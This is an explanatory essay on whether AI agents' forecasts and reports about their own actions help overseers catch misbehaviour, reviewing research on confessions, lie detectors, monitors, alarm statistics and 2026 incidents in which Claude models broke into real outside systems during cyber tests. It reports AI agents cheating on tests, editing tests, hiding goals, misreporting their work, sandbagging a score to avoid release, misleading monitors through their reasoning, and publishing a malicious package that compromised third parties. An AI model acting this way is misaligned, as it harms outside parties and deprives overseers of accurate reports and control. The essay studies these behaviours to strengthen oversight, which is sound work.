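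Honesty may not be enough either, because more than one forecast can be honest. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct once readers reacted to them. The first and last have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so an AI aiming only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. Similarly, an agent might work carefully or cut corners depending on which it had predicted.

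Repeated retraining can remove the incentive to exaggerate. The developer fits the forecast to the outcomes that the last version produced, collects new outcomes and fits it again. In the coding example, a forecast of 70% leads to a true rate of 74%, a forecast of 74% leads to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the true rate. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the forecast's influence on outcomes is weak enough and the measure of error has a suitable mathematical form. Without those conditions, it can fail to converge. Even when it does converge, the final forecast may not be the one with the best consequences.

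None of this work tested language-model agents. The theory shows what a forecaster would gain by exaggerating, but a model would have to discover that gain in training, or work it out by reasoning, before it could affect the model's forecasts.

### Training models to act as they say

If forecasts can influence conduct, developers could use them to improve it. Pres and colleagues distinguish two ways to make a model's behaviour and self-description agree. Developers can change the description to fit the behaviour, as they do when they train a model to state its true accuracy, or change the behaviour to fit the description. Models often describe themselves as better behaved than they are, so Pres and colleagues suggest using those descriptions as a training signal.

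Training an agent to act as it forecasts would turn the flattering bias in self-forecasts into an advantage. If a coding agent says it never edits tests, the developer would treat that answer as a standard, run the agent on many repairs, and reward the runs that meet it. The developer wouldn't need to write a separate rule for each situation. The method works only if the agent's stated standards are good, and it has no effect on behaviour the agent openly endorses.

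The main risk is that training changes the forecast instead of the behaviour. If agents are rewarded when their forecasts match their actions, an agent that edits tests can earn the same reward by stopping or by predicting that it will edit them. It may even earn the reward with a forecast too vague to check against any log, such as "I will make whatever changes are needed". Developers can reduce this risk by setting the forecasts in advance and training only the actions. Even then, both may change, since Blandfort and Pawar found that training models to describe their behaviour also changed the behaviour.

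Pres and colleagues acknowledge two related dangers. A model could become so cautious that it never contradicts itself but is no longer useful, so they recommend combining consistency training with rewards for helpfulness, or limiting how far the training can change the model. A model could also learn to appear aligned consistently when under scrutiny. They still expect consistency to help oversight on balance, because a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent across a wide range of questions. Their position paper reports no experiment in which a model learned to act as it had forecast.

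Some experimental evidence from much simpler systems suggests that learning to predict oneself changes the predictor. *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* describes small neural networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, classify photographs or judge whether film reviews were positive. The researchers also trained some of the networks to predict their own internal activity. These networks became simpler by two measures, one of which was how widely the connection strengths in the final layer varied. The more weight the researchers gave to self-prediction, the simpler the networks became, with little effect on their performance on the main task.

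The researchers hope that networks that can predict themselves will also be easier for others to predict. A commenter offered a more mundane explanation, that a network could always guess that its activity will be zero, and training would then make the guess more accurate by shrinking the activity. Such a network would improve its forecasts without learning anything about itself, much like the coding agent that becomes predictable by always cheating. The researchers agreed that they should compare self-prediction with a direct penalty on activity. Even if self-prediction does make a digit classifier simpler, that is weak evidence that it would make an agent behave better.

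### An agent with something to hide

So far the agent has cared only about its score. Suppose instead that it plans to disable a security check during a repair and wants the plan to succeed. If it forecast this honestly, the overseer would stop the job. The small reward for an accurate forecast is unlikely to outweigh the loss of its plan, so the agent will probably forecast an ordinary repair.

When an agent plans a change that its overseer would reject, its incentives depend on when the overseer compares the forecast with what happened. If software compares them immediately and can undo the change, lying gains the agent nothing unless it can also keep the change out of the log. The agent may do better to drop the plan or to make a forecast vague enough to cover the change.

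The overseer doesn't have to check every job. Suppose the agent would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain if the plan succeeded. A one-in-ten chance of detection then makes it indifferent between going ahead and giving up, and any higher chance should deter it. This works only if the agent can't tell which jobs the overseer will check. If it can, it will behave well on those jobs and build an excellent forecasting record that is no evidence of how it will behave on the others.

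A check that comes months later deters an agent only if the agent still cares about the penalty by then and its plan hasn't already put it beyond the overseer's reach. If nobody ever checks, the agent can say whatever makes the best impression. An agent without a plan can do the same, so a reassuring forecast that nobody will check is poor evidence of either good or bad intentions.

These arguments concern what a capable and calculating agent would do. They probably don't explain the misleading forecasts that researchers have already collected from models, since Blandfort and Pawar found little sign that the models were withholding accurate forecasts.

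### Forecasts of distant outcomes

Delayed checks are a problem even when the agent has no secret plan. In *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun considers a model that pursues only rewards it will receive soon. During training, developers can check its forecasts against events for up to about a month ahead, but they grade longer forecasts immediately, on how convincing they seem. The model therefore learns to forecast the next month accurately and to make its longer forecasts sound convincing, even though it could make good long-range forecasts too.

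Arun's solution is to divide a distant forecast into a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, it works as follows:

1. On 7 August, the model forecasts what it will say on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it forecasts what it will say on 7 October. The developers use this answer to score the August forecast.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the winner, and the developers score the September forecast.
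4. On 7 November, the result comes in, and the developers score the October forecast.

The October model does best by predicting the real winner. The September model can predict this, so it does best by giving its own estimate of the winner, and the same reasoning applies in August. Each model is rewarded within about a month, but the whole chain depends on the election result. An overseer could use the same method to ask whether a repair will cause a failure within three months.

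A shared bias can build up along the chain. If each model adds three points of optimism to the forecast it expects from the next one, a chain of three forecasts ends up nine points too high. Actually scoring the forecasts should correct this, because each biased forecast would miss its target.

The last measurement has to be trustworthy. Without such a measurement, as Arun points out, the model could forecast anything as long as its later forecasts agreed. An AI that gained control of the reward system could decide what counted as correct, and earlier models would then forecast whatever that AI would reward. A model could also aim at a flawed measurement. If the developers judge a repair by the number of failures in an incident log, the model scores best by forecasting what the log will show, and a repair that stops failures from being logged will look like a success. The model must also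 believe that the developers will score its forecasts as promised, and it is more likely to believe this if they have kept such promises before.

The proposal is least suited to an agent's forecasts about its own work. Arun warns that a model may make self-fulfilling forecasts, and that these become much harder to prevent if the model acts in the world between forecasts. A coding agent that predicts no failures over the next three months can use that time to fix the faults or hide them. Using the model only for forecasting would avoid this, but Arun thinks it could make the model much less useful. The proposal includes no experiments, so it isn't known whether a language model would respond to the chain of rewards as intended.

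## Do reports after the act, or outside observers, tell an overseer more?

An overseer can also wait until the job is over and ask the agent what it did. By then the agent knows what its tools returned, so its report can draw on facts that a self-forecast lacks. The overseer can also ask an outside observer.

| Signal | What it draws on | When it arrives | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-forecast | The agent's intentions and its view of the job | Before the act | The agent |
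| Agent's report | The whole run | After the act | The agent |
| Outside model reading the log | Whatever the agent wrote and did | During or after the run | The overseer, though the agent chooses what to write |
| Developer's prediction | Earlier tests of the agent | Before release | The developer |
| Measured record | Results of similar jobs | Before the act, if someone has run enough of them | Whoever ran the jobs |

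An agent's report isn't necessarily accurate just because it comes after the act. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), models that read the log of their finished work still overestimated its score on hidden tests by an average of 13 to 40 points. Some false reports are more serious. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studied cases in which agents took an action after reading that it was not allowed. Depending on the model, between 5% and 71% of the reports that followed were false.

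### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to make reports more honest by rewarding them separately from the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers the user and then, on request, writes a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any difficult judgement calls. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

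In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of runs on average. This is a share of all runs, so it doesn't show what fraction of its violations the model confessed. The figure would be the same if the model had broken its instructions in only 4.4% of runs and never confessed.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives more detail on five tests of hallucination (made-up information). The model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of runs, hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, and confessed without having hallucinated in 11%. It failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations, and about 22% of its confessions were false. Results varied between tests. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved.

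Almost all the missed violations went unreported because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. For example, a coding agent can't report that its fix made expired passwords valid again if it hasn't detected the error.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might learn to confess instead of also deceiving the second scorer, which grades its confession. If a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, cheating earns more reward on average. If a false confession would also fool its scorer half the time, an honest one should succeed more often and earn more, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, which is easy to verify.

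OpenAI tested this with a scorer that was bad at counting words. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the scorer accepted more and more of these answers. The same scorer graded the model's confessions, but by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its miscounts.

The argument is weaker for subtle misconduct. For example, a scorer might overlook a hidden change 99% of the time if the model said nothing, but understand and accept a complicated explanation of it only 95% of the time. The model would then score higher by staying silent. It could also confess to a few small faults to make its report look thorough.

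It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest or only more thorough. The tests tempted the model to misbehave but gave it no particular reason to lie about it afterwards, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions even before the training. According to Barak and colleagues, the main change was that the model more often said it had failed an objective, where before it had said it was unsure. This is useful to an overseer, but it doesn't show that the training would make a model tell the truth when it has something to hide.

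Confessions were also better at describing what the model did than why it did it. In a test where a high score would supposedly stop the trained model's release, its confessions often included the wrong answers but not the aim of keeping its score down. Barak and colleagues add that confessions are less likely than the model's written reasoning to reveal problems that developers didn't think to ask about.

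### From small mistakes to hidden goals

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested models that had a reason to lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, wrongly in half the cases, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret second goal. In one, it planned a day trip for a user while arranging to share the user's location with an outsider indefinitely. It was instructed to keep the goal confidential.

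When Li and colleagues asked the original GPT-4.1 whether it had hidden goals, it always answered no. The trained version nearly always reported a hidden goal when it had one, and falsely reported one in at most 1% of ordinary runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals reported with the share of reports that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 with training. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

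The result depended on training the model both to make the mistakes and to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit errors already present in the conversation, follow-up questions recovered no details on any task, probably because the model already admitted such errors and the training had no dishonesty to correct. Developers who want honest reports may therefore need to train on situations where the model would otherwise lie.

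Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about self-knowledge. The secret goals were in the model's instructions, so it only had to reveal text it could read. A model might find it much harder to describe a goal it had acquired in training. The experiment's training also made the model less likely to follow its operator's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, from 72% of the time to 61%. Some of its apparent honesty may therefore have been disobedience of the order to keep the secret.

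Agents can report misbehavior during a run. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) taught agents to call a reporting tool as they misbehaved, which reduced GPT-4.1's rate of successful and undetected attacks from 56% to 6%.

### How stable are the reports?

A developer can't assume that a new version of a model will admit its failures as often as the last one did. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, repeated the same training 20 times on a small model that solved arithmetic puzzles. The model initially tended to admit when it had failed, and the training rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even a change in how the computer grouped its calculations, which should make no mathematical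 difference, could greatly change how often a model admitted failure.

These were mostly small models, and their training didn't reward admissions. Rewarding admissions directly, as OpenAI does, might make them more stable. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

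Training can also make an agent less candid. *AuditBench* (2026) gave models hidden behaviours and then trained them not to reveal those behaviours, which made them confess less often. A developer could have the same effect by accident if it punished an agent for everything the agent admitted.

Confessions can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), how often models confessed varied greatly with the wording of the question. A control model without any implanted habit still confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals, and the question largely determined which goals. An overseer should therefore ask the same questions of a model known to have nothing to confess.

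Lie detectors can't yet settle this question. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four kinds in *Did you lie?* and concluded that none can support confident claims about what a model believes. The detectors did well when models were prompted to lie, but most did much worse when training had made them lie.

### An observer inside the model, and others outside it

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several sources of information on the same conversations. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3.6-27B a second role, an observer that answers questions about what the model does as an assistant. They trained the observer to forecast the assistant's typical response to a prompt, and to infer the hidden instruction behind a finished response, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. The assistant never sees the observer's exchanges, so questioning the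 observer can't influence what the assistant does next.

The tests used finished conversations. The observer and the alternatives had to judge, for example, whether the assistant had changed a moral judgement to please the user, claimed to have run code it never ran, or proposed to cheat on a coding task.

| Source of the judgement | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer role in the same model | 0.907 |
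| Assistant given the same training, asked about itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant given general honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Original assistant, asked about itself | 0.776 |
| Two outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that the observer had privileged access, unlike the models in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues. But the two trained outsiders also did worse than an outside model without this training, so they may have been poor judges. The advantage also disappeared when the models reasoned in writing and then stated a probability. In that test, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model, scored 0.822. The other scores came from the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer, which a company that rents its agent may not be able to see.

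Practice at forecasting seems to have improved the observer's reports, though the tests didn't measure its forecasts. An observer trained only to predict the assistant's responses scored 0.878 when it judged finished conversations.

How often an outside observer reports cheating also depends on which model it is. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes teams of agents in which one member cheated. Anthropic's Claude models mentioned the cheating in about 87% to 97% of their final reports, while the other models did so in at most 20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference. An overseer who uses one agent to watch another should first measure how often the watcher reports cheating it has seen.

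### Scoring developers on their predictions

A developer that declares an agent safe to release is also making a forecast. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan suggests testing such forecasts. A regulator would use the developer's own test results to design new tests of the same kind with more varied inputs. It would describe them to the developer in a monitored setting where nobody could run them on the model. The developer would predict each result, and the regulator would compare the predictions with what the model did. Poor predictions could lead the regulator to require more testing, closer monitoring or a delay.

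Accuracy alone would be a poor standard, because a developer whose model rarely misbehaves could score well by always predicting good behaviour. Chan suggests comparing developers' predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. The regulator could also penalise underestimates of danger more heavily than overestimates, but developers might then exaggerate every risk, so Chan proposes judging their reasoning as well.

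Chan acknowledges that it may be simpler to run more tests without asking anyone to predict the results. It is also possible that nobody can predict them well, in which case the scores wouldn't distinguish one developer from another. Some evidence suggests that such predictions are hard even for specialists. In May 2024, Apollo Research tested for abilities it considered necessary for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of a model's own goals. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* reports that these tests were a poor guide to the results of the organisation's direct tests of scheming that December.

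A regulator could use the same procedure to test the value of the agent's self-forecasts by letting some developers consult them and seeing whether those developers' predictions improved.

### When to prefer another source

An overseer who wants to know how often an agent does something familiar should prefer a measured record to the agent's word. An outside model may also interpret that record better than the agent can. Blandfort and Pawar found this, and also found that other models' measured behaviour was a still better predictor. A record becomes less useful when the developer retrains the agent, the job is unlike earlier ones, or the agent could tell that the earlier jobs were tests.

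An outside model is a better source than the agent when the log contains the evidence, as it does when an agent edits a test or deletes a folder. It is also safer when the agent would lose something by telling the truth, provided the outside model has no incentive to hide what the agent did. The agent's own report is most useful for plans not yet in the log, such as which files it intends to change. Even then, the agent may not be the only source, since Fayyazi and colleagues found that they could use a model's internal activity to predict unauthorised actions before the agent took them.

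### What only an advance forecast offers

A report after the act comes too late to prevent harm. If an agent deletes live customer records during a repair, an honest report afterward helps the company find out what it has lost, but a forecast of the deletion would have given the company a chance to refuse. A measured record of past behavior is also available beforehand, but it gives only the odds for jobs of that kind, whereas the agent can name the records it intends to delete.

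An agent also has to make a forecast before the result is available. By the time it writes a report, it has the test results and can see which changes left traces, so it can fit its account to them. It may do this without intent to deceive, much as people in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they hadn't made. Suppose the coding agent changes a third file, then reports that the change was always part of the repair. The overseer can't tell from the report whether this is true. If the agent said at the start that it would edit only two files, and it can't alter the record of that statement, the overseer knows that the third file was not in the agent's stated plan.

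## When does a gap between forecast and outcome point to misbehaviour?

A coding agent that edits a file it didn't forecast editing may still be honest, because agents often depart from their plans for good reasons. To judge whether the gap points to misbehaviour, an overseer needs to know what else could have caused it and how often misbehaviour causes such gaps.

### What causes a gap

At least seven things could explain the third file, and most of them leave a trace.

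| Cause | How it could lead to a third edit | What the overseer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The agent edits an extra file on one such job in ten | Repeat runs of the same job give different results |
| Overconfidence | The agent thought the fault was simpler than it was | Forecasts miss in the same direction on many jobs |
| A surprise in the environment | A second copy of the date code turned up elsewhere | A tool result just before the edit explains it |
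| Changed instructions | A user asked for another date format halfway through | A message arrived between the forecast and the edit |
| A forecast made in a different context | The agent gave its forecast in a chat, without seeing the code | The gap shrinks when the agent forecasts with the real files and tools in front of it |
| Poor self-knowledge | The agent habitually tidies neighbouring files and doesn't know it | An outsider with the agent's record predicts the edit |
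| Deception | The agent planned the edit and left it out | Gaps cluster where the truth would have cost the agent something |

The easiest check is to read the log between the forecast and the edit, where any new instructions or surprising files will appear. Running the job again from a clean copy shows whether the third edit happened by chance. Overconfidence and poor self-knowledge are visible only over many jobs.

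Deception is hard to tell from poor self-knowledge, since both can lead an agent to repeatedly forecast better behaviour than it shows. To help distinguish them, an overseer can vary who the agent is told will read the forecast. An agent that doesn't know its own habits should give the same forecast each time, but one that is hiding them may change its forecast depending on the reader. This test isn't conclusive, though. Blandfort and Pawar found that wording alone can shift a model's forecasts a long way.

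A change of context can produce a large gap without any dishonesty. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same conflicts in several formats. In each conflict, the model had to either do something harmful to preserve a goal or refuse and lose it. Placing the conflict in a fictional scenario made the model more likely to refuse, though the conflicts' ranking by risk stayed largely the same. The model acted harmfully more often when it replied with a tool call instead of free text, and less often when it had to discover the conflict by searching a mailbox. Jaipersaud and Creager measured choices rather than forecasts, but a similar model's forecast could be accurate for a chat and still be wrong for a task with tools.

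An agent's teammates can also change how it behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Such an agent could have sincerely promised not to cheat before joining the team, and then cheated anyway. The overseer would find the explanation in the team's shared record.

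### Misbehaviour that leaves no gap

An agent that says it will rewrite the failing test and then does so has made an accurate forecast. Software that only compares forecasts with logs would not flag this, so someone also has to read what the agent proposes to do.

There is also no gap when the overseer didn't ask the relevant question, as with the repair that made expired passwords valid again, or when the forecast is vague. For example, "I will update the files involved in date handling" is true even if one of those files is the test. The overseer can prevent this by asking for a list of files and counting an edit to any other file as a gap.

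An agent that doesn't regard its conduct as wrong is harder to deal with. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests whose rules limited what models could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often called it permitted. Such a model could promise not to cheat, cheat by AISI's definition and believe that it had kept its promise. The overseer would find a gap between forecast and outcome only by applying AISI's definition rather than the model's. A forecast about a specific action, such as changing the test file, avoids disagreement over what counts as cheating.

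Some models may also be unable to foresee their own misbehaviour. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* calls an AI unknowingly misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers that it will do something egregious. One example is an AI with a secret loyalty that a password activates. Until it sees the password, it acts as an ordinary assistant and may not know about the loyalty. Another is an AI that has never thought about seizing power, comes across an obvious opportunity and decides on reflection to take it.

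An AI may be unaware that some trigger would make it misbehave. It would then sincerely forecast good behaviour, and its actions would match its forecasts until the trigger arrived. Neither a lie detector nor a request for a confession would reveal the problem. The gap between forecast and outcome would appear only with the harmful act, which may be too late if the act is a bid for power. For a coding agent, the trigger could be as ordinary as a release deadline ten minutes away. If the agent has never worked under such a deadline, neither its self-knowledge nor its record will reveal what it would do.

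The essay estimates that 4.5% of misaligned AIs in the near future would be of this kind. This figure is the product of three quick guesses: a 25% chance that the AI can't learn its values by introspection, a 30% chance that it can't infer them from its past behaviour or by reasoning about future situations, and a 60% chance that it can't discover them by experiment although humans can. Multiplying them is valid only if each guess assumes the earlier conditions hold. An AI that is bad at introspection is probably also worse than average at reasoning about itself, so if the guesses were made separately, the product is too low.

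### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the overseer's software raises an alarm whenever a gap exceeds some limit. Three numbers determine how likely it is that the agent misbehaved on a run that set off the alarm. They are the share of all runs in which the agent misbehaves (*p*), the share of misbehaving runs that set off the alarm (*h*), and the share of honest runs that set it off (*f*). Bayes' rule combines them:

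probability of misbehaviour given an alarm = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, provides realistic values for *p* by measuring how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan found a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the tracker's rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. This calculation assumes that the alarm fires in 80% of misbehaving runs and in either 20% or 1% of honest ones.

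In 1,000 runs, an agent that cheated as often as Fable 5.2 would cheat in 41 and behave honestly in 959. The alarm would fire in about 33 of the cheating runs. If it also fired in 20% of the honest runs, it would raise about 192 false alarms, and only 33 of 225 alarms, or 15%, would come from cheating runs. If it fired in only 1% of the honest runs, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and 77% of alarms would come from cheating runs.

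| Agent | Cheating rate | Chance of cheating after an alarm (20% false alarms) | Chance of cheating after an alarm (1% false alarms) | Chance of cheating with no alarm (1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 3% | 39% | 0.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 15% | 77% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 81% | 99% | 17% |

The same alarm is therefore least informative about the best-behaved agent. Even if only 1% of honest runs triggered a false alarm, most alarms about GPT-6.2 Astra would be mistaken. For most to be correct, that rate would have to be below 0.65%. For Grok 4.7, the absence of an alarm offers little reassurance, since about one in six runs without an alarm would still involve cheating.

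The cheating rates are uncertain. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, the chance that an alarm is right is 49% at the low end of that range and 87% at the high end. The tests also contain shortcuts to exploit. In one test, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent will probably cheat less often on jobs that offer no shortcut.

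An overseer should also adjust the assumed rate of misbehaviour to the situation. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Under the assumptions above, with a 1% false-alarm rate, an alarm would be correct 98% of the time for agents with a cheating neighbour and 62% of the time for the others.

Two gaps that are each weak evidence of misbehaviour can together be fairly strong evidence, but only if they have separate causes. If two independent gaps each had a 20% false alarm rate and both appeared in a run by Fable 5.2, the chance of misbehaviour would rise from 15% to 41%. But gaps often share a cause. For example, a second copy of the date code could lead an honest agent to edit an extra file and overrun its time estimate, so the second gap would add almost no evidence to the first.

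### A missed success forecast and a broken promise

If the coding agent forecasts an 80% chance that its repair will succeed and the repair fails, the overseer learns very little about the agent's conduct, because honest agents often fail too. Suppose honest runs fail half the time and misbehaving runs always fail. For an agent that misbehaves on 4.1% of runs, a failure would raise the probability of misbehaviour from 4.1% to only about 8%.

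Even that figure is probably too high, because agents usually cheat to appear to succeed. If cheating runs failed only a tenth of the time, a failed repair would lower the probability of misbehaviour to under 1%. An agent that succeeds surprisingly often on hard jobs may deserve more attention than one that often misses its forecasts.

If the agent edits the test file instead, the overseer learns much more, because honest agents seldom have a reason to do this after promising not to. If honest agents do it on 1% of jobs and misbehaving agents on 80%, the chance that the agent is misbehaving is the 77% shown in the table. In the other 23% of cases, the edit has an innocent explanation, such as a test that expected the wrong date or an automatic formatter that rewrote every file in the folder. An overseer can check for both in a few minutes.

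Editing the test would be suspicious even without a forecast, but the agent's promise not to do so rules out the excuse that it didn't know the tests were off limits. The forecast adds little if the company already forbids test edits and its software checks for them. Forecasts should add more for actions that are often legitimate, such as changing a setting that other programs share, because no general rule can forbid them and overseers can't tell from the log alone whether the agent had planned them.

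### The conditions for a useful gap

A gap between forecast and outcome is strong evidence of misbehaviour when such gaps are much more common in misbehaving runs than in honest ones. The forecast has to be specific enough for misbehaviour to contradict it, but too much detail causes false alarms. An agent asked to forecast exactly how many lines it will change, for example, will be wrong on nearly every honest job. The overseer should ask for detail about things that honest work seldom touches, such as tests, access permissions, stored data and connections to outside systems.

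The forecast should also cover a short period, because surprises and new instructions accumulate as a job goes on. Agents rarely departed from a next move stated in a fixed format, but they often departed from their plans. An overseer can let the agent revise its forecast as it learns more, if it does so before acting and the software keeps every version. If the software kept only the latest version, an agent could promise to leave the tests alone, then announce a test edit just before making it, and the log would match the forecast.

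Someone other than the agent has to control the record of what happened. If the agent can alter the log, the alarm will miss the runs in which the agent has most to hide. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. Those systems raised a security alert, which didn't depend on anything the model reported.

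The overseer also needs to know how large the gap normally is for this agent on this kind of job. Without that, the overseer doesn't know the false alarm rate and can't interpret an alarm. A long record of kept promises can mislead if the agent had no reason to break them. In the simulated agentic settings that Jaipersaud and Creager used, rates of harmful action were low mostly because runs never reached the choice, rather than because agents refused. For the coding agent, the informative jobs are those on which the first honest repair failed its test.

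To help explain a gap, an overseer can show an outside model the log up to the unexpected edit, without the agent's reasoning, and ask what a careful engineer would do next. If the model proposes the same edit, something in the log probably justified it. This is better than asking the outside model to forecast the agent's actions. Both the model and the agent might forecast that the agent would leave the tests alone, so an overseer who dismissed every gap where both were wrong would also dismiss cheating. Suppose the log check explained 19 of every 20 gaps in honest runs and none in misbehaving runs. A 20% false alarm rate would fall to 1%, and the chance that an alarm about Fable 5.2 was right would rise from 15% to 77%.

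### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Incidents at Anthropic show how these conditions can fail. On 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident. Their task was to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

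Claude Mythos 5's behaviour was the most worrying. It decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and wait for its practice target to install it. It succeeded after about 1,400 actions. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter that company's live database. Throughout, in its written reasoning, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation.

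Nobody questioned the models during the original runs. If an overseer had asked Mythos 5 for its next action, the answer "I will upload this package to PyPI" would have matched the log. But the model expected the upload to affect only the exercise, and it affected strangers. To catch this error, an overseer would have needed a forecast of the consequences and an independent record of which systems the model reached. Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and found all four incidents again.

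Anthropic also paused the recorded runs at various points and asked the models questions, which comes close to collecting self-forecasts. It asked an internal research model that had broken into another organisation's system whether it would continue if it knew for certain its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated it would not. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with its task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

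Those answers may have correctly described what the model would do if it believed the target was real. When Anthropic inserted a statement into a later point in the model's reasoning saying that the target was real, the model backed off every time. Its mistake seems to have been about whether the target was real. A forecast such as "I would stop if this were real" is of little use to an overseer when the agent decides whether the condition holds, so the overseer has to determine that separately.

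A comparison forecaster would have helped here. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, without the rest of the conversation, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The copies had the same abilities, so the difference must have come from what the model had already read and done.

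The comparison works only if the agent can't persuade the outsider that its actions are acceptable. When one of Anthropic's monitors read both Mythos 5's reasoning and its actions, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. For the internal research model, the monitor needed the reasoning and flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and their results. An overseer should therefore run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

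The timing of the question also mattered. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure was about 15% by the 250th action and near zero when it published the package. An overseer who asked early and kept the answer would have had a warning more than 1,000 actions before the harm, but asking only just before the upload would have given false reassurance. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. This suggests that the model was withholding something, although the company found no sign that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence either way.

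Promises about scope would quickly have become unreliable. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 didn't recognise its conduct as wrong when it attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When questioned at points during the attack, it said the company was real in 89% of answers, but it also said in 75% that it had permission. A forecast of its actions would have matched the log, and asking whether it would stay within its authority would usually have produced a reassuring answer. Anthropic exposed the problem by asking who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live systems. The model conceded every time that the permission did not cover them.

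The normal gap between forecast and outcome would also have been hard to establish. Such tests are meant to elicit offensive actions, so an alarm based on those actions goes off constantly. Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber activity flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript they checked, including many turns from before the models reached the internet.

In its first report, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

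### When the agent suspects a test

A common worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, which would make the normal gap measured in testing too small. Suppose 1% of honest runs set off the alarm in testing, but 5% do on real jobs, where files are messier and instructions change. For an agent that misbehaves on 4.1% of jobs, an alarm would then be right 41% of the time instead of 77%. If the agent also cheats more often when it thinks nobody is testing it, the value of *p* is wrong as well.

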